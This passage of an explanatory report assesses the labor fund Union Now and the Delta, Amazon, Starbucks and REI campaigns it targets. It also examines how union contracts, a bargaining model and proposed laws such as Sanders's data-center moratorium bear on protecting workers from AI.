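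A more serious problem is that Union Now has published no rule for choosing recipients, and there will never be enough money for everyone who qualifies. At the launch it was still deciding how to approve grants and was considering a workers' council. A council would know more than most donors about which campaigns were real and might be less likely to favor cases in the news. But it could favor its members' own employers or unions unless those members had to sit out the decisions. Letting donors vote, as EWOC does, is simpler but could repeat the popularity contest that hurt some of the Starbucks appeals.

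The employer-side consultancy LRI Online made a harsher criticism, predicting that workers "might not ever see any of that money" because "Big Labor can't keep their hands out of the cookie jar". It offered no evidence of misuse by Union Now, which had barely started to collect money. The same article urged employers in retail, food service and aviation to assess their vulnerability before the fund was established, which makes little sense if the money will never reach workers. Nelson's promise of low overhead doesn't prove that the money will reach them, either. Union Now could answer the criticism better by regularly publishing how much it collected, how much went to workers and how long they waited.

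### Money and weak law

Some union supporters think the main obstacle is the law, and that money can do little about it. *Leveraging the Laboratories of Democracy to Empower Workers* (2026), an article from Harvard's labor law center, argues that the law is failing to turn workers' desire for a union into representation. Brisack, who supports the fund, makes much the same complaint. A donor who pays an organizer's rent may put little pressure on an employer that can safely ignore a union for three years.

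This is a strong objection to the first two uses of the money. When Union Now supports a fired worker through a long case, the fund pays more each week, while the amount the employer owes may grow slowly or not at all. The fund could spend $32,000 on a worker whom the company ends up owing $6,000. Strike pay is different because the employer also loses sales or production each week. Grants for organizers and fired workers are therefore most useful when they keep together a group that could later strike or put other pressure on the company.

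Our Revolution Media concedes that the fund does nothing about slow enforcement or employers' use of delay, but argues that those tactics work largely because workers run out of money first. That seems right for strikes but less so for bargaining, where an employer can stall while workers still earn their normal pay. Better law would help in both cases, but workers who are fired now need help before Congress could pass it.

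States can provide some of the same support with public money. NYU Wagner (2025) lists laws that let strikers collect unemployment insurance among the measures states can take. Employers object that their taxes fund the system, so such laws make them help pay for strikes against themselves. The advantage for workers is that a state program can pay every eligible striker, even 10,000 at once, without waiting for two million people to donate.

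## What has Union Now done, and where do its target campaigns stand?

Union Now has not yet had a visible effect on the campaigns it set out to help. Nearly eight months after the rally, neither Nelson's writing nor the main press coverage gives a total for money raised or names anyone who has received a grant. Delta's flight attendants are still trying to get an election. Workers at Starbucks, REI and Amazon's Staten Island warehouse had no first contract as of the latest reports on each. Lack of money makes all four campaigns harder but is not the main obstacle in any of them.

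### The fund's first eight months

When Nelson spoke to Wimbish in April, Union Now had not finalized any grants. She expected it to know by about the end of May how much it could afford to give. In her 30 June essay for *The Nation*, Nelson restated the group's purpose but did not give a total, name any recipients or contributing unions, or say whether the workers' council she had been considering now existed.

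None of this shows that the fund has failed. A charity that uses the calendar year for its accounts has until the following May to file its first annual tax return, and it can ask for six more months. Some recipients would also have good reason to stay anonymous, since they may not want their employers to know they are organizing. But the fund could publish a total without identifying anyone, as Coworker Solidarity Fund already does.

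Until Union Now publishes figures, any effect it has had can be judged only from the campaigns. The table covers the three targets Nelson named, plus REI, whose workers spoke at the rally.

| Campaign | Stage reached | Latest report | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta flight attendants | Collecting cards for an election | November 2026 | Getting enough cards within a year |
| Amazon, Staten Island | Order to bargain, no contract | June 2026 | Amazon's legal challenge |
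| Starbucks | Union at about 600 stores, no contract | March 2026 | Too few stores to put much pressure on the company |
| REI | Union votes won at 12 stores, no contract | May 2026 | Deadlock over the terms |

### Delta and the Railway Labor Act

Nelson's union has been trying to organize Delta's flight attendants for decades, and its current campaign began in 2019, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). One Mile at Time's *Delta Warns Of “Inner Turmoil” From Flight Attendant Unionization Efforts* reports that the union lost an earlier vote by 9,544 to 9,216. The union would have won if 165 people had voted the other way.

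Airlines come under the Railway Labor Act, not the law that governs Starbucks and Amazon. Congress passed the act in 1926 to keep labor disputes from stopping the trains, and extended it to airlines ten years later. It requires a union to organize everyone who does the same job across the whole company. Starbucks workers can win an election at a single store with 25 employees, but Delta's flight attendants in Atlanta, Seattle and New York all have to vote together.

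The union needs signed cards from a majority of the attendants to get that vote, Shepardson reports for Reuters. The National Mediation Board accepts only cards signed within the year before the union files. Delta has about 29,000 flight attendants, so the union needs about 14,500 cards in twelve months. At most other private companies, cards from 30% of the workers are enough for an election.

The expiry rule helps explain why the campaign can seem close to an election for years. According to One Mile at a Time, the union claimed in November 2024 to be within weeks of having enough support to file. Organizers told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they collected a record number of cards in June 2025, during a summer when storms disrupted Delta's flights. On 22 September 2026, the campaign was still asking attendants for cards on its website, Delta AFA, and had announced no filing there.

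Winning the election would not let the attendants strike soon. An airline contract stays in force while the two sides negotiate a new one, and the Mediation Board can keep them in talks for as long as it thinks an agreement is possible. Workers may strike only after the Board decides that further talks are hopeless and a 30-day waiting period has passed. The president and Congress can then delay or prevent the strike. As Fortune (2024) reported, the Board turned down a request from American Airlines' flight attendants, and Sanders and 31 Democratic senators complained that these restrictions let airlines drag out talks for years. The restrictions also protect passengers from being stranded by a dispute they have no part in.

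The Act also sends recognition disputes to the Mediation Board, so a recognition strike is not realistic at Delta. Even if the union filed for an election tomorrow, it would have to win and then probably bargain for years before Union Now's strike pay was of any use.

#### The senators' letter and the case against the union

Members of Congress have been pressing Delta to stay neutral. More than 170 signed a letter in June 2026, following a similar one in February 2024 (Labor Caucus, 2026). On 9 September, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey wrote to Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, objecting to emails in which the company had reportedly told flight attendants that signing cards would cause "inner turmoil". *Warren, Markey Urge Delta Air Lines CEO to Remain Neutral*, from Warren's office, also includes a flight attendant's more serious allegation that Delta told trainees not to discuss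 a union on board and encouraged them to report colleagues who mentioned one.

Delta told Reuters that it welcomed discussions with the senators, had a "strict non-interference policy" and did not tolerate intimidation by anyone, but it did not promise to stay silent. The campaign publicized the letter on its website. The letter had no legal force, and no neutrality agreement or election filing is known to have followed.

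The senators argued that the Act already requires neutrality because it forbids an airline to "interfere with, influence, or coerce" workers in choosing a representative. Their reading of "influence" is too broad. In 1930 the Supreme Court interpreted the word to mean an employer using its power over workers to pressure them, not ordinary communication with them. Delta may therefore tell attendants that they earn more than their unionized peers, but it may not threaten to cut their profit-sharing if they sign cards. If the attendant's account is accurate, the order to report colleagues would be much harder to defend than the emails.

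An advocacy group, not Delta, has made the fullest recent case against the union. In *Feds should not control what flight attendants can hear from Delta*, Guenthner (2026) writes that Delta's attendants have higher base pay and profit-sharing than those at American and United, and have had raises five years in a row. Attendants at rival airlines spent years on old pay rates while their unions negotiated. Guenthner adds that Nelson's union would collect about $17 million a year in dues. That is roughly $590 per attendant, or about 1% of a $60,000 salary.

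These are good reasons for an attendant to hesitate. Recent events at Frontier, a budget airline whose attendants already belong to Nelson's union, support the warning about slow contracts. The attendants picketed in Atlanta in November after two years of talks without a raise, according to Aero Crew News' *Frontier Flight Attendants Picket Atlanta Airport Over Two-Year Contract Stalemate* (2026). But Delta can change its pay and profit-sharing when it likes, and a contract would prevent that. Delta may also pay well partly to stay nonunion, in which case its attendants already benefit from the threat of a union.

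Money could help the campaign somewhat, because stipends would let volunteers spend more time collecting cards before the old ones expire. But Nelson's union can already pay for a campaign, and its harder task is to persuade a majority of a scattered workforce that is paid well by the industry's standards. Nelson also has a conflict of interest, because she leads both the fund and the union that would gain the members. She should stay out of any decision about grants for Delta workers.

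The campaign's front page promotes material on workplace injuries and safety, and does not mention AI. Flight attendants have unusual protection from automation because federal safety rules require airlines to carry at least one for every 50 seats.

### Amazon's legal challenge

Workers at JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, voted for a union in 2022, and it joined the Teamsters two years later. They still have no contract because Amazon says the election was invalid. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026) reports that the NLRB ruled on 1 April 2026 that the company had illegally refused to bargain. The ruling also let Amazon take its challenge to court.

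The Teamsters (2026) were premature in calling the JFK8 workers "the first group ever to force the company to recognize their union". Amazon still maintained that it had no duty to bargain, according to FreightWaves' *Staten Island showdown*. A company spokesperson told Smith (2026), in *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain Despite Company’s Objections*, that the National Labor Relations Board's certification of the election was "wrong on the facts and the law".

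The order does protect the union from one effect of the delay. Duane Morris' *NLRB Clears Path for Amazon to Challenge Staten Island Union Certification* explains that the new union's protected first year will now start only when Amazon begins to bargain in good faith. Amazon therefore cannot use up that year by litigating, though it can still benefit from turnover among the workers who voted in 2022.

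A second case, at a delivery center in San Francisco, is at an earlier stage. In June the Teamsters announced another order requiring Amazon to bargain, and Amazon said it was appealing (Bhutani, 2026, *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain With Teamsters at San Francisco Facility*). This order came from a single NLRB judge, not the Board. *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility* (Campbell, 2026) notes that the case may give the Board's Republican majority a chance to rethink when the Board can order an employer to bargain. If the majority changes that standard, the workers could lose their order.

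More money would not speed up the courts, and the Teamsters have 1.3 million members whose dues can pay for lawyers. Grants would be more useful to people like Sloss, the delivery driver who told the rally that his co-workers were too tired and too short of money to organize. Striking will also become easier for Amazon workers. Under a settlement that the Teamsters announced along with the JFK8 ruling, Amazon will stop deducting time from workers' leave when they strike.

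The settlement and the JFK8 order both came before Union Now's launch, so it cannot take credit for them. The San Francisco order came afterwards, but it resulted from a legal case that the Teamsters were already pursuing.

Automation matters more at Amazon than in the other three campaigns. The company said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, and warehouse jobs are among those Sanders expects to disappear. The JFK8 case is about whether the 2022 election was valid, but automation makes delay more useful to Amazon. If the case takes several more years, the union may begin bargaining in a warehouse that needs far fewer people, where a strike would do the company less harm.

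### Starbucks and the limits of a long strike

The Starbucks union represents workers at about 600 of the chain's roughly 10,000 company-run stores. It still had no first contract in mid-March 2026, more than four years after the first store unionized. Bloomberg Law's *Starbucks, Union Working to Revive Long-Stalled Contract Talks* (2026) reports that the union made a new offer in February and that the company proposed to resume talks in person on 30 March.

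The union had already tried a long strike, which began on 13 November 2025, one of the chain's biggest promotional days, and involved about 150 stores, KVIA reported. The company said it had spent months bargaining in good faith. Michelle Eisen, who helped lead the first campaign in Buffalo and now works for the union, called the strike a "tipping point".

The strike reached only 1.5% of company-run stores, which is probably the main reason it did not force a quick settlement. LRI's *Why New Seasons settled a first contract while Starbucks remains unresolved* compares Starbucks with New Seasons, a grocery chain with 853 employees at ten stores in one metropolitan area. More than 80% of the grocery workers who voted authorized a strike. The union set a deadline in a busy season, and the chain settled just before it. LRI advises employers, but union organizers could also learn from its comparison.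 New Seasons managers could see that a strike would hit most of their business at once, while Starbucks could lose every striking store for a month with little effect on its total sales.

Money matters more at Starbucks than at Delta because baristas earn little and an open-ended strike can use up their savings. If 20 people struck at each of the 150 stores, paying each striker $500 a week would cost $1.5 million a week. The payments would keep the strike going, but customers could still go to thousands of other stores. Stipends for people organizing new stores would probably help the union more in the long run.

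The union has mainly demanded higher pay, better staffing and a settlement of its legal complaints. AI has not been a central issue. Starbucks has introduced AI tools to help baristas, but a contract that raised pay and guaranteed hours would help workers whether or not those tools eventually cut jobs.

### REI, where a small fund could matter most

REI came closer to an agreement than the other companies. In August 2025, REI and the unions announced that they would negotiate for all 11 unionized stores together and aimed to finish by the end of January 2026 (REI, 2025). In return, the union dropped its unfair labor practice complaints, according to The Seattle Times (2026). That allowed talks to proceed but also relieved some of the legal pressure on the company.

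The talks produced an offer, but REI (2026) and the unions announced on 5 February that workers had rejected it by 98.5%. Three weeks later REI declared an impasse and imposed the economic terms of its final offer. American law allows an employer to do this when the two sides are truly deadlocked. The union denied that they were deadlocked and filed new claims. If the labor board agrees with the union, it can order REI to restore the old terms and make up any lost pay, though that could take years.

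REI imposed its terms six weeks before Buckley spoke at Terminal 5. UFCW's *REI Fails to Reach Agreement with Union After Months of Negotiations* (2026) calls them wage cuts and notes that the negotiators had already reached 25 tentative agreements on other matters. REI said it was still working towards a contract.

Another round of talks failed at the end of April, and the union called for a boycott of REI's Anniversary Sale. A boycott suits workers without much money because they can keep earning during it. REI replied that harming the business put jobs, wages and benefits at risk. That warning is fair if a boycott lasts long, but threatening sales is also one of the few ways the workers can give the company a reason to improve its offer.

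On 29 May, the UFCW announced that about 119 workers at an REI store in San Diego had voted to join the union, making it the twelfth REI store to unionize and the largest (Bloomberg Law, *San Diego REI Workers Unionize Twelfth Store After Boycott*, 2026). Union Now had already launched, but it was due to finish counting its first donations at about the time of the vote, so a grant from the group is unlikely to have decided the result.

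The dispute at REI is over pay and working conditions, not AI, and it is small enough for donors to affect. If none of the 12 stores has more than 119 union workers, there are at most about 1,400 in all. Paying each of them $500 a week during a two-week strike would cost at most about $1.4 million. Even a fully funded strike might not win a contract, because REI's other stores and its website would stay open. But a strike during a major sale would put more pressure on REI per dollar spent than a long strike at a few Starbucks stores would put on Starbucks. That makes REI a better first target for a small fund than the three larger companies Nelson named.

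## Could stronger unions protect workers from AI?

Stronger unions could protect some workers from AI for a while, mainly by controlling how employers introduce it and by winning a share of the money it saves. They could do much less for workers whose employers no longer need them. The speakers at Terminal 5 treated organizing as an answer to AI without explaining how it would work, and AI is not the main issue in any of the campaigns Union Now hopes to help. The best evidence comes from unions that already have contracts in film and television, ports, newsrooms and hospitals.

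### What a contract can require

American law makes a unionized employer bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but leaves it freer to make business decisions such as which machines to buy. Unions therefore often bargain over what a new technology does to their members rather than over whether the employer may have it. They have several kinds of terms to choose from:

| Term | What workers get | Main weakness |
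|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to object or bargain before a tool arrives | The employer may go ahead when the time is up |
| Consent | A veto over a particular use | The employer may find a use that the contract doesn't mention |
| Limits on use | A ban on some kinds of automation | Technology can change faster than the wording |
| Staffing floors | A minimum number of jobs per machine or project | The jobs disappear if the employer closes the operation |
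| Retraining | Skills for other work | There has to be other work |
| Severance | Money after a dismissal | People whom the employer never hired get nothing |
| A share of the gains | Payments that rise with output | Only those who still have jobs usually collect them |

Severance makes replacing people more expensive, but often not by much. If a machine saves a company $60,000 a year on one job, a $30,000 severance payment cancels out only the first six months of savings.

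Many union members have no contract terms on automated management or monitoring. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one such term, most often a duty to notify workers. More than 40% weren't sure what their contract required, so the true share may be higher. The survey did not cover AI that replaces people.

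More union contracts now include terms on AI, especially in journalism. The NewsGuild, a union for journalists, had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms by July 2026, its president told Axios (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). Its parent union, CWA, counted 58, apparently at an earlier date.

The number of AI clauses in union contracts is a poor guide to how much they protect workers. Seven booksellers at a shop in Washington, D.C., won a contract in 2026 under which AI may enhance their work but not replace them, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. A small bookshop gives up little by agreeing to that, but employers with more to gain from AI have more reason to refuse. Two large public-sector unions in Ontario have brought AI terms into contract talks, and Canadian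 HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) points to an arbitration ruling as a sign of employers' resistance.

### The Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America won its first AI terms in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. John Rogers, a co-chair of the guild's AI committee, told the guild's magazine, Written By, that the studios had at first refused to negotiate over AI protections.

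The 2023 contract did not ban AI, but it removed much of the savings studios could make by using it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to fix, it must therefore treat that person as the screenplay's first writer and can't pay only the rewrite fee. Studios must also tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated, and can't require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT. Writers can choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

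The terms seem to have held at first. Written By reported in 2025 that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to work on AI-generated ones. But a studio could hide such use, and AI at the time may not have been able to write scripts worth filming, so the contract may be only part of the explanation.

The next contract, which took effect on 2 May 2026, kept these terms and added a requirement that studios notify the guild when they license writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment for the writers. The WGA's summary mentions a right to that discussion but no right to payment. The studios own the copyright in the scripts, so the guild could not stop them from licensing the scripts and was asking for a share of the proceeds.

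The guild's health fund was a more urgent problem. A shrinking industry had left writers with fewer jobs, and medical costs were rising fast. To get the money they needed, the negotiators accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The fund should receive at least $321 million in additional contributions, mostly from the companies. But the writers cannot count on reopening the AI terms until 2030, when AI will probably write much better scripts than it does now.

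The contract's AI terms don't require studios to hire writers, but another part of the contract requires some television series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who runs the series. The 2026 contract extends that rule to more pay-television and streaming series from 2027. It may save more jobs than the AI terms do, because studios have to fill those positions however good their software is.

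### The East Coast dockworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) won stronger limits on automation than the writers did. Its members closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024 and went back to work with a promise of large raises but no agreement on automation. In February 2025 nearly 99% of those voting approved a six-year contract, which Fortune (2025) reported would raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour.

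The *2024 Annual Report* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, sets out the contract's automation terms. Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. Every new crane must have a human operator, and employers can't introduce new technology until the two sides agree on staffing and protections for workers. But the contract sets deadlines for those talks and sends unresolved disputes to an outsider. The union can delay new technology and bargain over it, but can't always block it.

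The contract also allows semi-automated cranes, which move containers part of the way with no human input. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that workers at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, lift and place the containers by video, so one person can handle several cranes. Employers agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. The Port of Virginia had 116 such cranes and planned to add 36, so the rule would create 152 jobs there if it applied to them all. Labor Notes judged that this was still less work than ordinary cranes would need. The new jobs in New Jersey were in maintenance rather than crane operation.

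USMX and ILA's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) requires employers to pay for training workers who have to use new equipment. Dockworkers also share in the gains through a "container royalty", which shippers have paid on each ton of cargo since 1960 to make up for the work lost when containers replaced loose freight. Employers had come to keep half of the royalty above a certain tonnage, but the new contract gives workers all of it. Labor Notes estimated that this could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports.

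The royalty may be the most useful idea here for other unions, because it is tied to cargo rather than hours worked. If machines help a port move twice as much cargo, the payments double even if nobody works more hours. But only workers who still have jobs on the docks receive them.

Employers soon began to use the freedom they had kept. In March 2025, Matt Leech, the chief executive of the terminal operator Ports America, told a shipping conference that his company would start remote operation of yard equipment at some terminals "almost immediately". Lloyd's List (2025) reported that the company had already built the system but had held back because of the old contract. Drivers would work from an office and no longer spend time traveling to and from the machines. Leech accepted that the company could not simply replace a person with a machine. Remote drivers still have jobs, but remote control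 also brings the company closer to needing fewer of them.

### Politico's journalists and Kaiser's nurses

A notice clause can limit an employer's use of AI if the union enforces it. Politico's first union contract, which journalists ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect their work or could lead to layoffs, according to The Stand, a labor news site. Politico then used AI to publish live summaries of political events and to write policy reports for subscribers, without giving notice or having editors check the results. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both tools. Politico later agreed to shut down the report writer and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

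This was a clear win for the union, though the ruling took 15 months. The win also depended partly on how bad the tools were. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The journalists would have had a much weaker case if the company had given notice, bargained, and used a more accurate tool with an editor in charge.

Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit health system, agreed in August 2025 to involve workers much earlier in its decisions about AI. The agreement covers about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff in the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced in April that these workers had ratified their new contracts after nearly 11 months of bargaining.

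Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' 2025 agreement, *AI and Technology*, creates a task force with five members from each side. The task force will discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets and recommend how to develop and introduce it. Kaiser must also inform the unions of any new AI that monitors productivity or performance. The company's more than 3,500 existing teams of managers and frontline workers will suggest problems that AI might solve.

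The two sides argued longest over when workers should be involved. The unions wanted a role from the moment Kaiser identified a problem and began to consider solutions, while managers worried about confidentiality and pointed out that many parts of the organization chose their own technology. The agreement gives workers a say but not a veto. It mentions the job protections in Kaiser's earlier contracts but adds no ban on AI layoffs, and one of its stated aims is "accelerated" adoption.

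Eastern Illinois University went further on layoffs in 2026, promising not to eliminate union positions through layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to AFT (2026), the national teachers' union. An employer can usually give several reasons for a layoff, so a direct link to AI could be hard to prove. The promise also does not stop the university from leaving a position empty when someone retires. So far AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has increased dismissals, and a no-layoff clause does not help a graduate looking for a first job.

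### Do unions slow the adoption of AI?

Economists have good reason to expect unions to slow investment in some cases. Once a company has paid for a machine, the union can demand higher wages out of what the machine earns. A company that expects this may buy fewer machines or put them in workplaces without a union. But high union wages also make labor-saving machines more attractive, and workers who trust they will keep their jobs may be more willing to point out where a tool would help and where it fails.

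Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, found some evidence that unions can help. They observed the negotiations at Kaiser, where a joint group spent more than 150 hours on AI. Managers wanted to move quickly, but both sides recognized that leaving workers out often caused the delays managers feared. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* adds that frontline staff were more receptive to AI when reassurance came from union representatives they knew.

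Kaiser is an unusually favorable case. Its partnership with its unions is 29 years old, and Kochan and colleagues call it unique among large American employers. Kochan was also more than an observer, since he had presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers before bargaining began. Their study describes how the two sides reached an agreement, so it cannot yet show whether the agreement will speed up AI, save jobs or improve care.

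Survey evidence does not suggest that unions keep workplace technology out. In a 2024 survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, union workers were 33% more likely than nonunion workers to report regular automated monitoring, and 82% more likely to report that software regularly assigned their schedules or tasks. Unionized employers may use more of this technology, perhaps because they are larger, or union members may notice it more because their contracts often require employers to tell them about it.

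Unions may have more influence over the kind of AI that companies choose. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* draws on a case study of Deutsche Telekom to argue that strong labor rights push companies towards AI that complements workers' skills. This is plausible for a company that competes on quality and cannot easily dismiss staff. But German labor law gives workers far more say over technology than American law does, so an American union might not get the same result from bargaining alone.

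### When a strike stops working

All these agreements depend on the employer needing something from the workers. The dockworkers could stop the cargo, and the writers could stop new scripts. Labor Notes reported that port employers wanted automated equipment partly to weaken strikes. If AI lets a company keep operating during a strike, the company has much less reason to sign such an agreement.

A simple bargaining model shows how this could affect pay. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what AI will do. V is the value of what a worker's job yields, F is what the firm keeps without the worker, and u is what the worker can live on during a dispute. The worker will not accept less than u. The firm will not pay more than V − F, because above that it would do better without the worker. If they settle halfway between the two, then:

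pay = u + ½(V − F − u)

| Situation | V | F | u | Pay | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm gets nothing without the worker | 100 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| AI can do part of the work alone | 100 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with a larger strike fund | 100 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| AI can do more of the work alone | 100 | 60 | 40 | Nothing left to bargain over | — |
| AI also makes the worker more productive | 140 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 |

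One worker who walks out usually has little power, because the firm can hire someone else and so F is high. If everyone walks out together, F falls, and this reduction is most of what a union adds. AI raises F again, as does anything else that lets the firm keep operating, such as the thousands of Starbucks stores that stay open when a few hundred baristas strike.

A strike fund raises u, the income workers have to live on during a strike. In the model, raising u by 10 raises pay by only 5, a quarter of the 20 that the worker lost to AI. A larger fund can't recover the whole loss, because once F is 40, the firm can keep 40 by running without the strikers and will not pay them more than 60. When F reaches 60 and u is still 40, neither side gains anything from an agreement. Union Now's grants would therefore help workers less the more easily AI can replace them.

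The last row is more hopeful for workers but also supports Sanders's complaint about who benefits. AI has made the job worth 40 more, and pay is back at 70. But the firm now keeps 70 instead of 30, so its owners have taken the entire gain. The worker would get half of the gain, raising pay to 90, only if AI raised V without raising F. Unions therefore have a practical reason to prefer tools that need a person.

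The model treats all workers alike, but automation often leaves a few people in charge of very expensive equipment. A handful of technicians who could stop an automated port might win excellent pay even as the total number of jobs fell. The model also ignores that strikers can hurt a company's reputation and that customers may refuse to accept a machine's work. But none of this helps much in a fully automated operation, where there is nobody to go on strike. Fuller mentions "lights out" factories, so called because they reportedly need no lighting.

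### Why the timing of a contract matters

Workers get better terms if they bargain before the employer can replace them. In the model, a union that settles when F is 0 gets pay of 70. If AI then raises F to 40, its members keep that pay until the contract expires, while workers who start bargaining after the rise can expect only 50. The early union could also accept slightly lower pay in return for a minimum staffing level or a share of the gains that would last into later contracts.

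The West Coast ports show how hard it is for a union to win back what it has given up. A separate union there agreed to let employers use fully autonomous cranes. S&P Global reported that the union had limited success in making up for those concessions when it later negotiated a new contract, though the tentative agreement did specify how many mechanics employers had to assign to automated terminals.

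Bargaining early is difficult because employers who expect to replace workers will resist long commitments, and nobody can write precise rules for machines that do not exist yet. Early contracts also expire. The dockworkers' contract runs until the end of September 2030, five months after the writers' contract ends. Employers generally have to keep most existing terms in place while negotiating new ones, but in a real deadlock they can impose their final offer, as REI did.

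Most American workers cannot take advantage of the timing because they have no union contract. Unions are weakest in the office work that AI can most easily do, and Axios reports that they represent only 4.4% of workers in computer occupations. Software engineers who began organizing today might need more than a year to win a first contract, if they won one at all, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. This is the best argument for Union Now's emphasis on new unions and first contracts, but it is also a reason to doubt that a small fund can organize enough people in time.

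### The risk of pricing workers out

Employers argue that resisting automation can destroy the jobs a union is trying to save. If one company must keep workers it doesn't need, a rival that automates can charge less and take its customers. The unionized company may then shrink or close, and its minimum staffing requirement would no longer protect workers' jobs.

Port employers made a more optimistic version of this argument during the dispute. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume after switching to modern cranes. The employers say hours worked rose equally, which meant more union jobs. A port with little land may well need such cranes to grow. But the employers chose this single example during a contract fight, and some of the terminal's additional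 cargo may have come from other ports, which would have lost work.

The competitive risk is smaller when all the main rivals sign the same contract. The writers' agreement covers the major studios, and the ILA's covers container ports along the whole East and Gulf coasts, so a studio or port operator gains little by trying to undercut the others on those terms. A union at a single bank or software company doesn't have that advantage. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that union density alone is sometimes not enough and calls for bargaining across whole industries. Industry-wide agreements would still leave companies exposed to foreign rivals and to new firms that start with AI and hardly any staff.

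Unions can reduce the danger by asking for part of the savings from automation instead of trying to block it. A container royalty adds to an employer's costs, but it lets the employer use the better machine and share the proceeds with workers. The right choice also depends on how quickly people can find other work. Slowing automation to give older workers time to retire is easier to defend than keeping an unnecessary job forever.

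### Power outside the workplace

Unions also act through politics, which is the best reply to the bargaining model. Workers can still vote when their employer no longer needs them, and a law can cover people without a union and apply to every competitor in the country at once. Axios reported that union leaders were pressing Congress on AI within days of the Union Now rally. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for laws that would make it easier to bargain. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that rules unions have negotiated could easily become federal policy if Congress had the will.

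But unions need dues, volunteers and members to influence elections, and they lose all three when their members lose their jobs. According to a summary of one of his columns for In These Times, Nolan believes that "Political power comes from labor power". If he is right, unions would need to win legal protections while employers still depend on their members, because they would lose political power as AI weakened them at work.

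The dockworkers had both kinds of power. President Biden declined to use his authority to interrupt their strike, and Trump publicly backed them against automation after meeting their leaders in December 2024. The employers complained of political interference, while the union's president gave Trump full credit for the agreement. That was surely too generous, since the union had just shown that it could stop container traffic on two coasts five weeks before a presidential election, which few other groups of workers could do.

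## What laws on AI have Sanders and union leaders asked for?

Sanders has asked Congress to halt the building of AI data centers, give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and shorten the standard work week to 32 hours. Union leaders share his alarm about AI, but only the shorter week has broad union support, and construction unions are lobbying against the halt. Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December 2026. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

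### The press conference of 16 April

Four days after the rally at Terminal 5, Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with the leaders of several of the country's largest unions. The other speakers, according to AFT, were Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, Jamie Brown of National Nurses United, and Weingarten and Nelson, who had both also spoken in New York.

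The New York rally raised money to help workers organize, while the leaders in Washington wanted laws. Weingarten asked, "Why should we be doing this contract by contract", when AI was a national issue. She has a point, because about nine in ten American workers have no union contract, and a law could cover them before Union Now or anyone else organizes them.

The leaders' requests differed. Shuler wanted workers to fight for protections in their contracts and Congress to add broad safeguards, according to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. Fain compared AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which he said had come with false promises of new jobs and retraining. He also said he had been pushing for a 32-hour week, Axios reported. Nelson said that "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in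 place".

Sanders used the event to promote the data-center moratorium that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced three weeks earlier. Yet only Nelson and Brown explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Weingarten later told reporters that she had stood beside Sanders that day but that "we did not call for the moratorium."

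### A halt to new data centers

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would stop companies from building new AI data centers, the enormous buildings full of computers that they need to train and run their models. It would also stop upgrades to existing data centers and work at half-built sites.

The ban would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 16,000 homes, that either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. This second test depends on the equipment, not its use, so the ban could cover a scientific supercomputer that does little AI work.

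The bill sets no end date. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that ensured:

- federal approval of AI products before their release
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and a public share of AI companies' wealth
- limits on later data centers, which could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and would need local consent and union labor

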